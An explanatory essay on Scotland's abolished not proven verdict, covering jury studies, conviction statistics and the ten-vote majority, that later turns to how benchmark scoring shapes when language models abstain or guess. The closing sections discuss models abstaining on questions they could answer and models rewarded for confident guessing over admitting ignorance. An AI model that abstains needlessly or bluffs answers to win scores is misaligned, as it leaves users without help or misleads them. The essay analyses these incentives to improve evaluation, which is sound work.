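Some jurors who were not offered the not proven verdict wanted it. Half of the two-verdict juries brought it up, usually because they were finding the decision difficult, although neither the judge nor the first questionnaire had mentioned it. One juror in the assault trial said it was "quite clear" that there was not enough evidence and wished for a not proven verdict. The lack of evidence was already a sufficient legal reason to vote not guilty, so this juror seems to have wanted a different word for the acquittal rather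 than a way to avoid deciding.

### Compromise

After the trial, the researchers asked all jurors which verdict a jury should return when its members need to compromise. Not proven was chosen by 31 per cent and not guilty by 17 per cent. Not proven therefore had a reputation as a compromise, but more than two-thirds of jurors did not choose it even when asked specifically about compromise.

Jurors described not proven as a compromise in five of the 32 juries that could use it, and all five returned that verdict. In one, a juror began to wonder what would happen without the verdict and another replied, "We would be here all week." Other jurors disapproved of it. One in a two-verdict jury called it "a bit of a cop out", and one in a three-verdict jury complained that most people choose the middle ground because it is "the easiest option".

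Compromise is most useful to a jury that has to agree. Among the mock juries that had to seek unanimity, three fewer failed to reach a verdict when not proven was available. The option may have helped some of them agree, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Real Scottish juries could reach a verdict without anyone changing sides, so they probably had much less reason to compromise than these mock juries did.

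Some jurors also switched between the two acquittal verdicts as they talked. Of the 431 jurors who could choose from three verdicts, 12 per cent went from not guilty to not proven and 4 per cent went the other way. Only 48 of these 69 jurors gave a reason, and two-thirds of those 48 said the discussion had persuaded them. The jurors who moved to not proven could have been drifting towards the middle verdict. They could instead have been joining the largest group, as jurors in the study often did, since not proven was the most popular verdict at the start.

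The Scottish Government researchers found one sign that the third verdict made the job more comfortable. Jurors with only two verdicts were slightly more likely to be dissatisfied with the experience. They may have wanted an easy way to avoid a hard decision, or they may have felt that neither available verdict matched what they thought.

### How often real courts used it

When the mock juries had the choice, they used not proven for 24 of their 26 acquittals. Real juries used it much less often. According to Chalmers, Leverick and Munro in *Not proven*, courts using jury procedure returned 359 not proven verdicts and 818 not guilty verdicts in 2016–17, so not proven made up 31 per cent of those acquittals.

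The share has since risen a little. The Scottish Government's *Criminal proceedings statistics* (2026) gives the outcomes for 2023–24 by type of court.

| Court, 2023–24 | Who decides at trial | Not guilty | Not proven | Not proven as a share of acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Court | Jury | 232 | 155 | 40% |
| Sheriff court, solemn procedure | Jury | 506 | 254 | 33% |
| Sheriff court, summary procedure | Professional judge | 1,979 | 440 | 18% |
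| Justice of the peace court | Lay justices | 455 | 23 | 5% |

In the two jury courts, 409 of 1,147 acquittals (36 per cent) were not proven verdicts, compared with 16 per cent in the courts without juries. The government's *Scottish criminal courts verdicts statistics* (2026) gives national totals for each verdict from 1969 to 2023–24, but these combine verdicts from juries and from judges sitting alone, so they are little use for studying juries.

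The figure of 36 per cent for the share of jury acquittals that were not proven may be too low. Thomas Ross, a senior defence advocate, noted in Scottish Legal News' *Case against Scotland's third verdict not proven, say QCs* that not guilty also covers cases in which the judge rules that there is too little evidence for the jury to consider. If the statistics count those cases as not guilty, juries chose not proven in a larger share of the acquittals they decided. Correcting for this would still be unlikely to bring the figure near the mock juries' 92 per cent.

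The researchers attribute this contrast, too, to their finely balanced scripts. Not proven is a natural description of a case in which the evidence comes close to proving guilt but perhaps not close enough. Real courts also hear cases in which the prosecution's evidence collapses, and juries then have more reason to say not guilty. Neither mock trial was a clear case, so the study cannot show whether juries fall back on not proven in clear cases. In Hope's earlier experiment, jurors apparently did not use the third verdict to avoid convicting on strong evidence, but 28 small juries provide only limited evidence.

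Court statistics cannot fill this gap, because they do not record how strong the evidence was. But they suggest that juries chose between not guilty and not proven partly by custom. Juries in the late 19th century used not proven for up to three-quarters of acquittals, more than twice the share today, and it seems unlikely that they were that much more evasive.

Alistair Bonnington defended the not proven verdict by arguing that it could hardly be a cop-out for indecisive jurors when sheriffs, who are professional judges, used it ten times as often. Chalmers and colleagues checked this against the 2016–17 figures. Courts without juries returned 875 not proven verdicts, about two and a half times as many as juries did, but they also returned more than six times as many not guilty verdicts. They returned more of both because they decide far more cases. An acquittal was about twice as likely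 to be not proven if it came from a jury.

Even so, Bonnington's argument has some merit. Experienced judges evidently found some use for the verdict. Sheriffs decide cases every week and know that the two acquittals have the same effect, yet they chose not proven for almost a fifth of their acquittals in 2023–24. Justices of the peace, who are not professional judges, hardly used it. If inexperience were the main reason for using the verdict, we would expect the opposite, though justices of the peace hear the most minor cases, which may affect their figures.

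### The dispute over rape trials

*End Not Proven*, Rape Crisis Scotland's page for its campaign with Miss M, argues that courts used the verdict disproportionately in rape cases. In 2019–20, not proven verdicts made up 44 per cent of acquittals for rape and attempted rape, compared with 20 per cent for all crimes and offences. The organisation worried that preconceptions about how a victim should behave made jurors reluctant to convict, and that the verdict gave them "an easy out".

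Scottish Legal News' *FOI reveals 'not proven' least used verdict in sexual offence trials* reports official figures showing that juries returned not proven in sexual offence cases between 72 and 113 times a year from 2016 to 2020, less often than either of the other verdicts. Ross said the data gave "little support" to the claim that juries used the verdict disproportionately, and called such talk "populist baloney". The Faculty of Advocates, the body for Scotland's courtroom advocates, made the same point to a parliamentary committee.

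Both sides had their numbers right, but they were answering different questions. A verdict can be the least common of three and still be far more common in one kind of case than in others. McCallum and Harvie-Clark, in *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, give the outcomes of rape and attempted rape cases for five years. (The table leaves out between one and five people a year whose cases ended without a verdict.)

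| Year | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven | Conviction rate | Not proven as a share of acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 99 | 106 | 42 | 39% | 28% |
| 2017–18 | 106 | 87 | 48 | 43% | 36% |
| 2018–19 | 142 | 97 | 70 | 45% | 42% |
| 2019–20 | 130 | 94 | 74 | 43% | 44% |
| 2020–21 | 78 | 31 | 42 | 51% | 58% |

In 2019–20, not proven was the least common outcome in rape cases, as Ross's figures showed it was for sexual offences generally. But 25 per cent of people prosecuted for rape received the verdict, about 20 times the rate of 1.2 per cent among everyone prosecuted.

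Most of that gap comes from the higher acquittal rate in rape cases rather than from how often courts chose not proven when they acquitted. Courts acquitted 56 per cent of people prosecuted for rape and 6 per cent of all people prosecuted, so acquittal of either kind was about nine and a half times as common in rape cases. (The overall figure includes many thousands who pleaded guilty or faced simple charges such as speeding.) Among people acquitted, not proven was a little over twice as likely in rape cases. Multiplying the two ratios gives the factor of 20. McCallum and Harvie-Clark also say that the high use of not proven may partly reflect the high proportion of acquittals.

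Even "twice as likely" overstates how much rape trials differ from others, because all rape trials had juries and most other trials did not. Not proven verdicts made up 44 per cent of acquittals for rape, about 1.4 times the 30.5 per cent for all jury acquittals from 2015 to 2020. The verdict was still used disproportionately in rape trials, but the difference is much smaller than in the most striking comparisons.

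The number of people acquitted of rape by a not proven verdict also rose, from 29 in 2007–08 to 74 in 2019–20, according to the Scottish Government's *Not proven verdict of homicide and rape/attempted rape* (2022). The number for homicide stayed below a dozen a year. More rape prosecutions may explain part of the rise, but they don't explain why not guilty verdicts fell after 2016–17 while not proven verdicts rose. By 2020–21, not proven verdicts outnumbered not guilty verdicts, although the pandemic had roughly halved the number of cases.

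The not proven rate remained higher for rape than for homicide after the pandemic. The Law Society reports a rate of 27 per cent for rape in 2022–23, compared with 4 per cent for murder and culpable homicide. The Scottish Government's *Criminal Proceedings in Scotland, 2022-23* records 345 people prosecuted for rape that year, of whom 155 were acquitted. If the 27 per cent is a share of those prosecuted, it represents about 93 people, or 60 per cent of the acquittals. Briefly's news summary, *Scottish parliament scraps legal verdict of not proven*, gives 61 per cent. Ross's description was accurate for the years he discussed, but not proven later became the usual form of acquittal in rape cases.

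Rape trials often turn on one person's word against another's, and mock jurors who watched the rape film were more likely than those who watched the other film to say that they could not choose between the accounts. The pattern is similar when judges sit alone. According to a note in the Scottish Government consultation paper, 12 per cent of people prosecuted for sexual assault in courts without juries received not proven, compared with 1 per cent of everyone prosecuted there. Jurors' inexperience cannot explain that difference. Something about these cases, perhaps the kind of evidence they usually involve, seems to have led both judges and jurors towards not proven.

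Rape Crisis Scotland could reply that judges have preconceptions too, and the figures do not rule that out. But calling the verdict an "easy out" implies that some of these juries would have convicted without it. How often juries chose not proven cannot show this, since they might all have chosen not guilty instead. The experiments comparing two verdicts with three are better evidence, but for rape they are inconclusive.

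### Why conviction rates cannot isolate the effect

Campaigners and politicians also linked the verdict to Scotland's low conviction rate for rape. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reports that critics compared a conviction rate of 43 per cent in Scotland with one of 68 per cent in England and Wales, where juries have only two verdicts. Ross answered that conviction rates for these crimes are lower in England and Wales as well, so the third verdict cannot be the whole cause. He was right, but it could still be part of the cause.

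Comparing the two countries' conviction rates cannot show whether juries used the verdict to avoid hard decisions, because a conviction rate depends heavily on which cases reach court. The Scottish Government's *Criminal Proceedings in Scotland* defines the rate as the number of people convicted divided by the number prosecuted. Suppose juries in two countries behave identically, convicting in 80 per cent of strong cases and 20 per cent of weak ones. Prosecutors in one country bring 50 strong cases and 50 weak ones, and juries convict in 50 of the 100, a rate of 50 per cent. Prosecutors in the other also bring 50 strong cases but only 10 weak ones, and juries convict in 42 of the 60, a rate of 70 per cent.

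Guilty pleas have a similar effect. They count as convictions even though no jury decides the case, and the Scottish database does not record how many there were. A country where more defendants plead guilty will have a higher conviction rate, whatever verdicts its juries can return.

Scotland's other rules also affected convictions. Letting juries convict by a simple majority made conviction easier. The corroboration requirement made conviction harder at trial, but it may have raised the conviction rate by keeping weak cases out of court. Nobody can isolate the effect of the not proven verdict by subtracting these other effects from the 25-point gap.

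Changes within Scotland support the same point without a comparison to England. The conviction rate for rape and attempted rape was 39 per cent in 2016–17, 43 per cent in 2019–20 and 61 per cent in 2023–24. Juries had all three verdicts throughout, so the rate can differ by more than 20 points without any change in the verdicts available. The largest rise came while not proven was making up a growing share of acquittals. The verdict may still have had an effect, since the rate might have been even higher without it.

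A comparison of Scottish rates before and after 2026 will also be hard to interpret, because Parliament raised the majority needed for conviction when it abolished the verdict. In *Sexual offence case statistics* (2025), a reply sent eight days after Parliament passed the bill, the Scottish Government said it held no analysis of its own on the verdict's impact in sexual offence trials and referred the enquirer to the meta-analysis by Jackson and colleagues.

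### "No opinion" in surveys

Survey researchers have a similar dispute about whether to offer "no opinion" or "don't know" as an option. Some argue that it filters out people who have no view and would otherwise invent one, while others argue that it encourages people who have a view, or could form one with a little thought, to avoid the effort. Avoiding effort in this way is called satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one.

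Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the two accounts with nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, put little effort into answering, or answered in secret instead of aloud. They also chose it more often late in the survey, when they were presumably tired. If the option had mainly filtered out people without opinions, removing it should have made answers less reliable. The researchers found no such loss, measured either by how consistent answers were over time or by how they responded to a change in the question. They concluded that the option may discard real opinions.

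Later experiments on factual questions point the other way. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys*, asked people who had answered "don't know" to give their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011), in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, discouraged "don't know" answers in two national surveys. People then gave many more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but most of the gain came from lucky guessing. When they had to supply their own answers, the gain was real but small.

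These findings are compatible. Someone who has never considered a policy can often form an opinion by thinking about it for a minute, so an easy way to decline may lose an opinion they could have given. But thinking harder will not tell them the name of a minister they do not know. A juror's task has elements of both. She has all the evidence, so more thought may show her that it proves guilt or that a witness is lying, but it will not help if the evidence is insufficient. The survey research therefore makes it plausible that some jurors used the verdict to avoid a hard decision, particularly as they voted after a long and tiring trial, but it does not show how common this was.

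Testers can apply the best-guess method to AI systems more easily than to jurors. They can take the questions on which a model abstained, require an answer to each and count how many are right. If each question has two equally likely answers, about half would be right by chance. A model that got 90 per cent right could have answered most of the questions, whereas at 50 per cent its users lost little when it abstained. Testers can also include easy questions to see whether the model abstains by default, which nobody could do with real Scottish juries. Jurors might avoid a decision because they are tired or reluctant to condemn someone, but when a model abstains too often, the most likely explanation is how its developers trained it.

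## How Scotland removed the verdict and raised the majority for guilt

On 17 September 2025, the Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 46, with one abstention, to abolish the not proven verdict (Law Society of Scotland, *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters*, 2025). The same Act raised the number of votes needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten. Ministers linked the two changes because they expected juries choosing between only two verdicts to convict more often. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims' groups all objected to some part of the package.

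### Why campaigners wanted the verdict abolished

According to Chalmers and colleagues, critics have made the same three complaints since 1846: that the not proven verdict conflicted with the presumption of innocence, encouraged jurors to avoid their duty, and stigmatised the accused. Victims' groups instead campaigned mainly over its effect on complainers and bereaved families.

In 1992 a Glasgow jury returned a not proven verdict in the trial of a man accused of murdering Amanda Duffy. Her family campaigned against the verdict for more than 30 years. In a 2023 submission to the Scottish Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee, they wrote that most families did not know the verdict existed until they heard it in court, and that learning it had the same legal effect as not guilty made those families more confused and angry.

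Rape Crisis Scotland told the committee that people often told survivors the verdict meant the jury had believed them. One survivor said that the man she had accused was living "a life of not guilty" although she thought the jury had accepted her account. The organisation acknowledged that some survivors took comfort from a not proven verdict and preferred it to not guilty. Abolishing the verdict could spare complainers this confusion, but an acquittal would still be distressing.

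In the Scottish Government's announcement of the change, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, similarly said that the verdict was widely misunderstood, denied complainers closure and could leave the accused with a lingering stigma. She also denied that the reform aimed to increase convictions. The Morning Star's *Scrapping 'Not proven' verdict about modernisation, not boosting convictions, says justice secretary* quotes her as saying that it was about "modernising" the system.

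Scotland's senior judges raised the more basic problem of how to reconcile a not proven verdict with the directions that jurors receive. A judge tells jurors to presume the accused innocent and to acquit if the prosecution fails to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution either meets that standard or does not, so a jury that follows the directions has no use for a second kind of acquittal.

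### Why many defence lawyers wanted to keep it

Defence lawyers worried about jurors who would not follow the directions so strictly. The Faculty of Advocates called the third verdict a "safety valve" and argued that some jurors understand "not guilty" as a declaration of innocence. A juror like this who thinks the accused probably committed a rape, but has a reasonable doubt, may convict rather than say "not guilty". Eight votes were enough for a conviction, so one such juror could send someone to prison.

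The Scottish Solicitors Bar Association added that jurors cannot always put graphic evidence out of their minds, even when the judge tells them to. One lawyer and academic who answered a government consultation believed that "many men and women today in Scotland" would have gone to prison without the not proven verdict.

The Law Society argued more narrowly that Parliament could not fairly remove the not proven verdict and keep the simple majority. It accepted that convicting on eight votes of 15 was incompatible with proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that no comparable country allowed it. But lawyers had traditionally justified the rule by pointing to other features of the Scottish system, including corroboration and the not proven verdict. Someone who thought the verdict illogical could still accept this argument.

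Chalmers and colleagues replied that fewer convictions do not necessarily mean fewer wrongful convictions, since nobody knows how many people acquitted by a not proven verdict were innocent. They added that the verdict may have stopped Scotland from adopting better safeguards. The Bryden Committee, for example, decided against extra protection from mistaken eyewitness identification because juries could already return not proven.

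Still, if a third verdict leads to fewer convictions in close trials, it presumably spares some innocent people along with some guilty ones. The dispute is partly about how many guilty people a system should acquit to protect one innocent person.

Both sides also had trouble with the evidence. The best support for the defence lawyers' prediction came from mock-jury research, but the Faculty thought such research was too limited to justify reform. It even said it knew of no evidence that not proven verdicts would become guilty ones.

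The Crown Office, Scotland's prosecution service, doubted that abolition would increase convictions. It argued that a juror who votes not proven presumably has a reasonable doubt, so she should vote not guilty if she has only two verdicts. It also pointed out that whole juries had convicted slightly more often with three verdicts in both the 2019 study and Hope's earlier one, but the difference in each study was a single jury, which is no evidence either way. The Crown Office also misread the 2022 murder experiment, giving conviction rates of 28 per cent with three verdicts and 46 per cent with two. Those figures are the numbers of people who convicted, and the actual rates were 35 and 59 per cent. That gap counts against the Crown Office's argument.

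### What the consultation found

The Scottish Government consulted the public between 13 December 2021 and 11 March 2022 and received 200 responses, 179 of them from individuals. Of those who answered the main question, 62 per cent wanted two verdicts and 37 per cent wanted to keep three.

People's opinions depended heavily on their role in the system. All eight advocacy organisations wanted two verdicts, while seven of the eight legal organisations wanted three. Most victims of crime favoured two, but most of the 30 former jurors and most of the six people who had faced criminal charges favoured three. Individual lawyers were less united than the legal organisations. Most of the 27 who responded supported a change, although more than 70 per cent of solicitors in a 2021 Law Society survey had wanted to keep the third verdict.

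People chose whether to respond, so the 62 per cent does not measure public opinion. A 2026 poll is a better guide, and its result was similar. YouGov's *Most Scots prefer the more standard two-verdict system* reports that 54 per cent of Scots preferred two verdicts and 33 per cent preferred three.

The consultation also asked whether the not proven verdict reduced the risk of wrongful conviction. Among respondents, 50 per cent said no and 36 per cent said yes, but 52 per cent thought that a two-verdict system should require more than a simple majority to convict.

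### How ten votes became the rule

An earlier bill had failed over the majority needed for guilt. Scottish Legal News' *Justice committee rejects bill on abolition of 'not proven' verdict* reports that most committee members wanted to abolish the verdict but could not support raising the majority from eight votes to ten.

The government's own bill, introduced in April 2023, proposed juries of 12 with eight votes needed to convict. The Criminal Justice Committee took much the same view as its predecessor. According to McCallum and Harvie-Clark, the committee concluded in March 2024 that not proven "has had its day", but that it had not heard compelling evidence for changing the jury's size or the majority.

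In a letter to the committee, Constance (2024) agreed to keep 15 jurors, because the proposal for 12 was meant to improve discussion and had little to do with the number of verdicts. But she would not keep the simple majority, because Scotland would then be the only comparable two-verdict system to use one. She proposed a two-thirds majority, which most of the senior judges also preferred if Scotland moved to two verdicts.

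Some critics thought two-thirds was too low. The Law Society had wanted 12 jurors to agree unanimously, and it warned that juries could now convict even if five members had significant doubts. Constance answered that requiring unanimity, or something close to it, would not be fair to everyone.

Rape Crisis Scotland thought a two-thirds majority was too high. It argued that if the not proven verdict had contributed to wrongful acquittals, it made no sense to abolish the verdict and then make convictions harder to get. Only 5 per cent of cases under jury procedure had ended in not proven in 2019–20, so it doubted that abolition needed such a drastic change to offset it. Conviction rates were already very low in some of the cases that concerned it most. Constance's letter gives a five-year average of 24 per cent for rape and attempted rape cases with a single charge and a single complainer.

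Prosecutors had similar objections to the 12-juror version of the bill. In a letter to the committee, *Evidence Session* (2024), the Crown Office (COPFS) reported that the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, found the possible changes "very concerning" and expected convictions to become far harder to secure. The Crown Office had also asked for the power to seek a retrial when most jurors voted guilty but too few for a conviction. Parliament did not add this power to the rules on verdicts. *Criminal juries and verdicts*, the relevant part of the Act, requires a jury to return not guilty whenever it lacks the necessary majority, so a nine-to-six vote for guilt results in an acquittal.

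The Act also changed the number of votes needed to convict when jurors drop out. A jury of 14 still needs ten, a jury of 13 needs nine and a jury of 12 needs eight. The old fixed requirement of eight votes was 53 per cent of a full jury but 67 per cent of a jury of 12. The required share now stays between 67 and 71 per cent.

Support for removing the verdict was broad, and probably broader than the final vote shows. The Act also created a specialist court for sexual offences and made many other changes, and the Law Society of Scotland reports that Conservative and Labour members objected to passing so much in one bill.

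The new rules apply only to trials that began on or after 1 January 2026. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that, for this purpose, a jury trial begins when the jury hears the indictment, and a trial without a jury begins when the first witness takes the oath.

### Whether ten votes cancel out the lost verdict

The simple model of 15 jurors who vote independently, without deliberating, illustrates why ministers linked the two changes.

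Suppose each juror has a 60 per cent chance of voting guilty when there are two verdicts. The odds of a guilty vote are then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The mock-jury experiments gave an odds ratio of 0.59 for adding a third verdict, which lowers the odds to 1.5 × 0.59, or 0.885. The chance of a guilty vote is then 0.885/1.885, or about 47 per cent.

If *p* is the chance that one juror votes guilty, the chance of exactly *i* guilty votes is C(15, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *i*), where C(15, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* jurors from 15. The sum from *i* = 8 to *i* = 15 is the chance of a conviction under the old majority rule, and the sum from *i* = 10 to *i* = 15 is the chance under the new one. The table repeats this calculation for jurors less and more inclined to convict.

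| Chance that a juror votes guilty, two verdicts | Same juror, three verdicts | Old system: three verdicts, eight votes | Verdict removed, still eight votes | New system: two verdicts, ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 47% | 40% | 79% | 40% |
| 70% | 58% | 74% | 95% | 72% |

In this model, removing the verdict alone almost doubles the chance of conviction at 60 per cent and more than triples it when jurors are evenly split. Also requiring ten votes brings the chance back to almost exactly where it was.

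Such a close match is partly luck, because the odds ratio is only an estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.76. At 60 per cent, the new system gives a 40 per cent chance of conviction whatever the odds ratio, but the old system's chance could have been anywhere from 23 to 60 per cent. The reform might therefore have made conviction much easier or much harder, even if every other assumption in the model is correct.

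The effect of the third verdict is less certain in rape trials. In pooled results from mock trials, jurors voted guilty 47 per cent of the time with two verdicts and 39 per cent with three. At those rates, the chance of conviction would fall from 19 per cent under the old system to 10 per cent under the new one. This weakly supports Rape Crisis Scotland's fear that the reforms together would reduce convictions.

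### What deliberation would change

Real jurors talk to each other, which could change the result of the calculation. Suppose discussion always brought all 15 jurors to the same view, and the chance that they agreed on guilty was 47 per cent with three verdicts and 60 per cent with two. The reform would then raise the chance of conviction from 47 to 60 per cent, and requiring ten votes for guilt would offset none of the increase, because every vote would be unanimous.

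Juries in England and Wales seem to reach agreement much more often than they would if jurors voted independently. If each of 12 jurors voted independently, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing guilty, about 91 per cent of juries would fail to get the ten votes they need for a verdict. The Law Society, citing research by Cheryl Thomas, puts retrials in England at around 1 per cent. Many English trials are less evenly balanced than this example, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

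Chalmers, Keane, Leverick and Munro also relied on the rarity of hung juries when they tentatively supported the higher majority. They argued that if juries are seldom closely divided, a two-thirds rule might reassure the public without much reducing convictions for crimes such as rape. But by the same reasoning, the rule would do little to offset any increase in convictions from removing the verdict, because it can change the outcome only when eight or nine jurors would vote guilty.

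Scottish juries may split more often than English ones, because nobody has to persuade the last few jurors. Katy Clark, a member of the committee, pointed out that nobody could say whether most Scottish juries were unanimous or divided eight to seven, or whether rape juries split differently from assault juries. Fulton MacGregor said it was not even clear whether convictions would rise or fall.

The new rule could also change how jurors discuss a case. Previously, eight jurors who favoured guilty could stop talking and convict. Now they have to persuade two more, while the other side needs only six votes to acquit.

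### What researchers can now find out

No conviction figures for trials under the new rules seem to have appeared yet. In *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, a student review based on work in July 2026, Douglas, Shahid and Gilmour (2026) concluded that the practical effect had yet to be fully assessed. One baseline is the Scottish Government's figures for 2023–24, when courts acquitted 140 of the 365 people prosecuted for rape or attempted rape (38 per cent).

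Researchers may learn more about how juries deliberate. The Contempt of Court Act 1981 had prevented them from asking jurors about their deliberations. According to a Scottish Government factsheet, they could ask only about matters such as jurors' experience of serving, understanding of legal terms and general attitudes. The restriction was meant to let jurors speak freely, protect them from intimidation and keep verdicts final.

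The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* created an exception that allows the Lord Justice General, Scotland's most senior criminal judge, to let researchers collect and publish jurors' statements, opinions, arguments and votes. The judge can attach conditions to that permission and later change or withdraw it. Under *Criminal juries and verdicts*, ministers who carry out or commission such research must publish a report and their response, and put both before Parliament.

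Scottish Legal News' *Spectre of juryless trials returns to Scotland* reports that the government awarded the research company Ipsos a £300,000 contract for a first project, which will study real deliberations in rape and attempted rape cases. Ministers want to know whether false beliefs about rape affect verdicts.

If the researchers record votes, they could also show how many juries finish with eight or nine members in favour of guilt, which was enough to convict under the old rule but is not under the new one. They will find it much harder to measure the effect of removing the third verdict, because the power to study deliberations took effect on the same day as the two-verdict system. Former jurors might still describe older trials, but only from memory.

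### Where the undecided cases go

When people lose an undecided option, they have to decide the cases they would have used it for. In Scotland, those cases could become convictions or not guilty verdicts, and the majority required for guilt affects how many become each. A higher majority lowers the risk of wrongful convictions but raises the risk of wrongful acquittals. If Parliament had removed the verdict and still required eight votes to convict, it would have changed the balance between those risks without openly deciding to.

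The same thing can happen when developers remove "undetermined" from an AI system that checks factual claims. Suppose the system had given that label to 20 claims, each with a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it now labels a claim true whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, it will call all 20 true and be wrong about eight on average. If the developers raise the threshold to 70 per cent, it will call all 20 false and be wrong about 12 on average.

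The higher threshold may still be the better choice if passing a false claim as true does much more harm than rejecting a true one. But it cannot restore the old results, as requiring ten votes for guilt might in Scotland. A not proven verdict already counted as an acquittal, so Parliament could aim to keep the same number of acquittals without it. The 20 undetermined claims had counted as neither true nor false, but now each must be marked one or the other, whatever the threshold.

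## How scoring decides when an AI system abstains

When a language model is allowed to answer "I don't know," how often it does so depends largely on how its developers score its answers, both in training and in the tests they use to compare models. Many well-known tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model never scores lower by guessing than by abstaining.

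Suppose two models take a multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each, and neither knows any of the answers. One guesses at random and scores about 25, while the other says it doesn't know each time and scores 0. Ranking them by score puts the guesser first, although it gave about 75 wrong answers and the other model gave none.

### The case against right-or-wrong tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring keeps models producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. They begin with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that has rarely or never seen it in the text can only produce a plausible date. If 20 per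 cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. They prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because an abstention always scores zero while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

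"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model marks each response from 1 to 10, and its marking guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The paper argues that adding more tests for hallucination is therefore unlikely to help much. On most of the tests that developers care about, a model that always guesses would still beat an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and one or two special tests would not outweigh that.

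The proof concerns a test-taker trying to maximise its score, but a model answering a user's question is not sitting a test. Test scoring can affect its answers only by influencing training. This happens directly when a test is also used for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers have used for both. Any response without the right number scores zero, so training on these problems gives a model no reason to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer. When a test is not used for training, its influence has to come through developers' choices, such as releasing whichever version of a model scores best. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it rather than measure it.

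Another reply is that users sometimes want a guess. If a program can check an answer in milliseconds, a wrong attempt does almost no harm, and a model that declines to try is less useful. This doesn't justify scoring medical questions the same way, so no single penalty for errors suits every use. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They write that the penalty would ideally match the harm an error does, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the user, so they would settle for somewhat arbitrary penalties as long as these are stated in the test.

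### The threshold formula

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The threshold is therefore 0.5 when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 0.75 when it is 3 and 0.9 when it is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. The same arithmetic gave a threshold of 10/11 for the juror who thought a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

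Suppose a calibrated model is given 100 questions. It has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 0.6 on each of another 30 and 0.2 on each of the last 30. The table shows the average results if the model answers or abstains on each question, whichever has the higher expected score.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score | Score if it answered everything |
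|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 16 | 30 | 38 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 | −60 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −300 |

In the last row, where the penalty is 9, answering the 40 best questions earns 36 points for right answers and loses 36 for the four errors, so the model scores the same whether it answers them or abstains. The model is the same in every row, and only the scoring differs. Without a penalty, abstaining on the 30 hardest questions lowers its score from 60 to 54, but with a penalty of 1, it raises the score from 20 to 38.

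Kalai and colleagues propose using the formula in reverse. Test designers would choose a threshold *t*, set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), and state both in the instructions for each question. (Their paper lists 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers and told candidates so. If the threshold isn't stated, a test favours whichever model's caution happens to suit the hidden penalty. If it is stated in every question, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

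These figures, too, hold only for a calibrated model. Suppose the model in the table estimates its chance of being right at 0.9 on the questions where it is actually 0.6. With a penalty of 3, it would answer 70 questions, get 16 wrong and score 6 instead of 24. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own scoring rule, which provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its chances correctly.

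### Training with different penalties

Several teams have trained models with a ternary reward, which scores right answers, abstentions and errors separately. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and varied the penalty for an error. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got around 2 per cent wrong, and abstained on about 60 per cent of the harder puzzles but only 10 per cent of the easier ones.

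They then trained versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, using a different penalty for each version. The results come from 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
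| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
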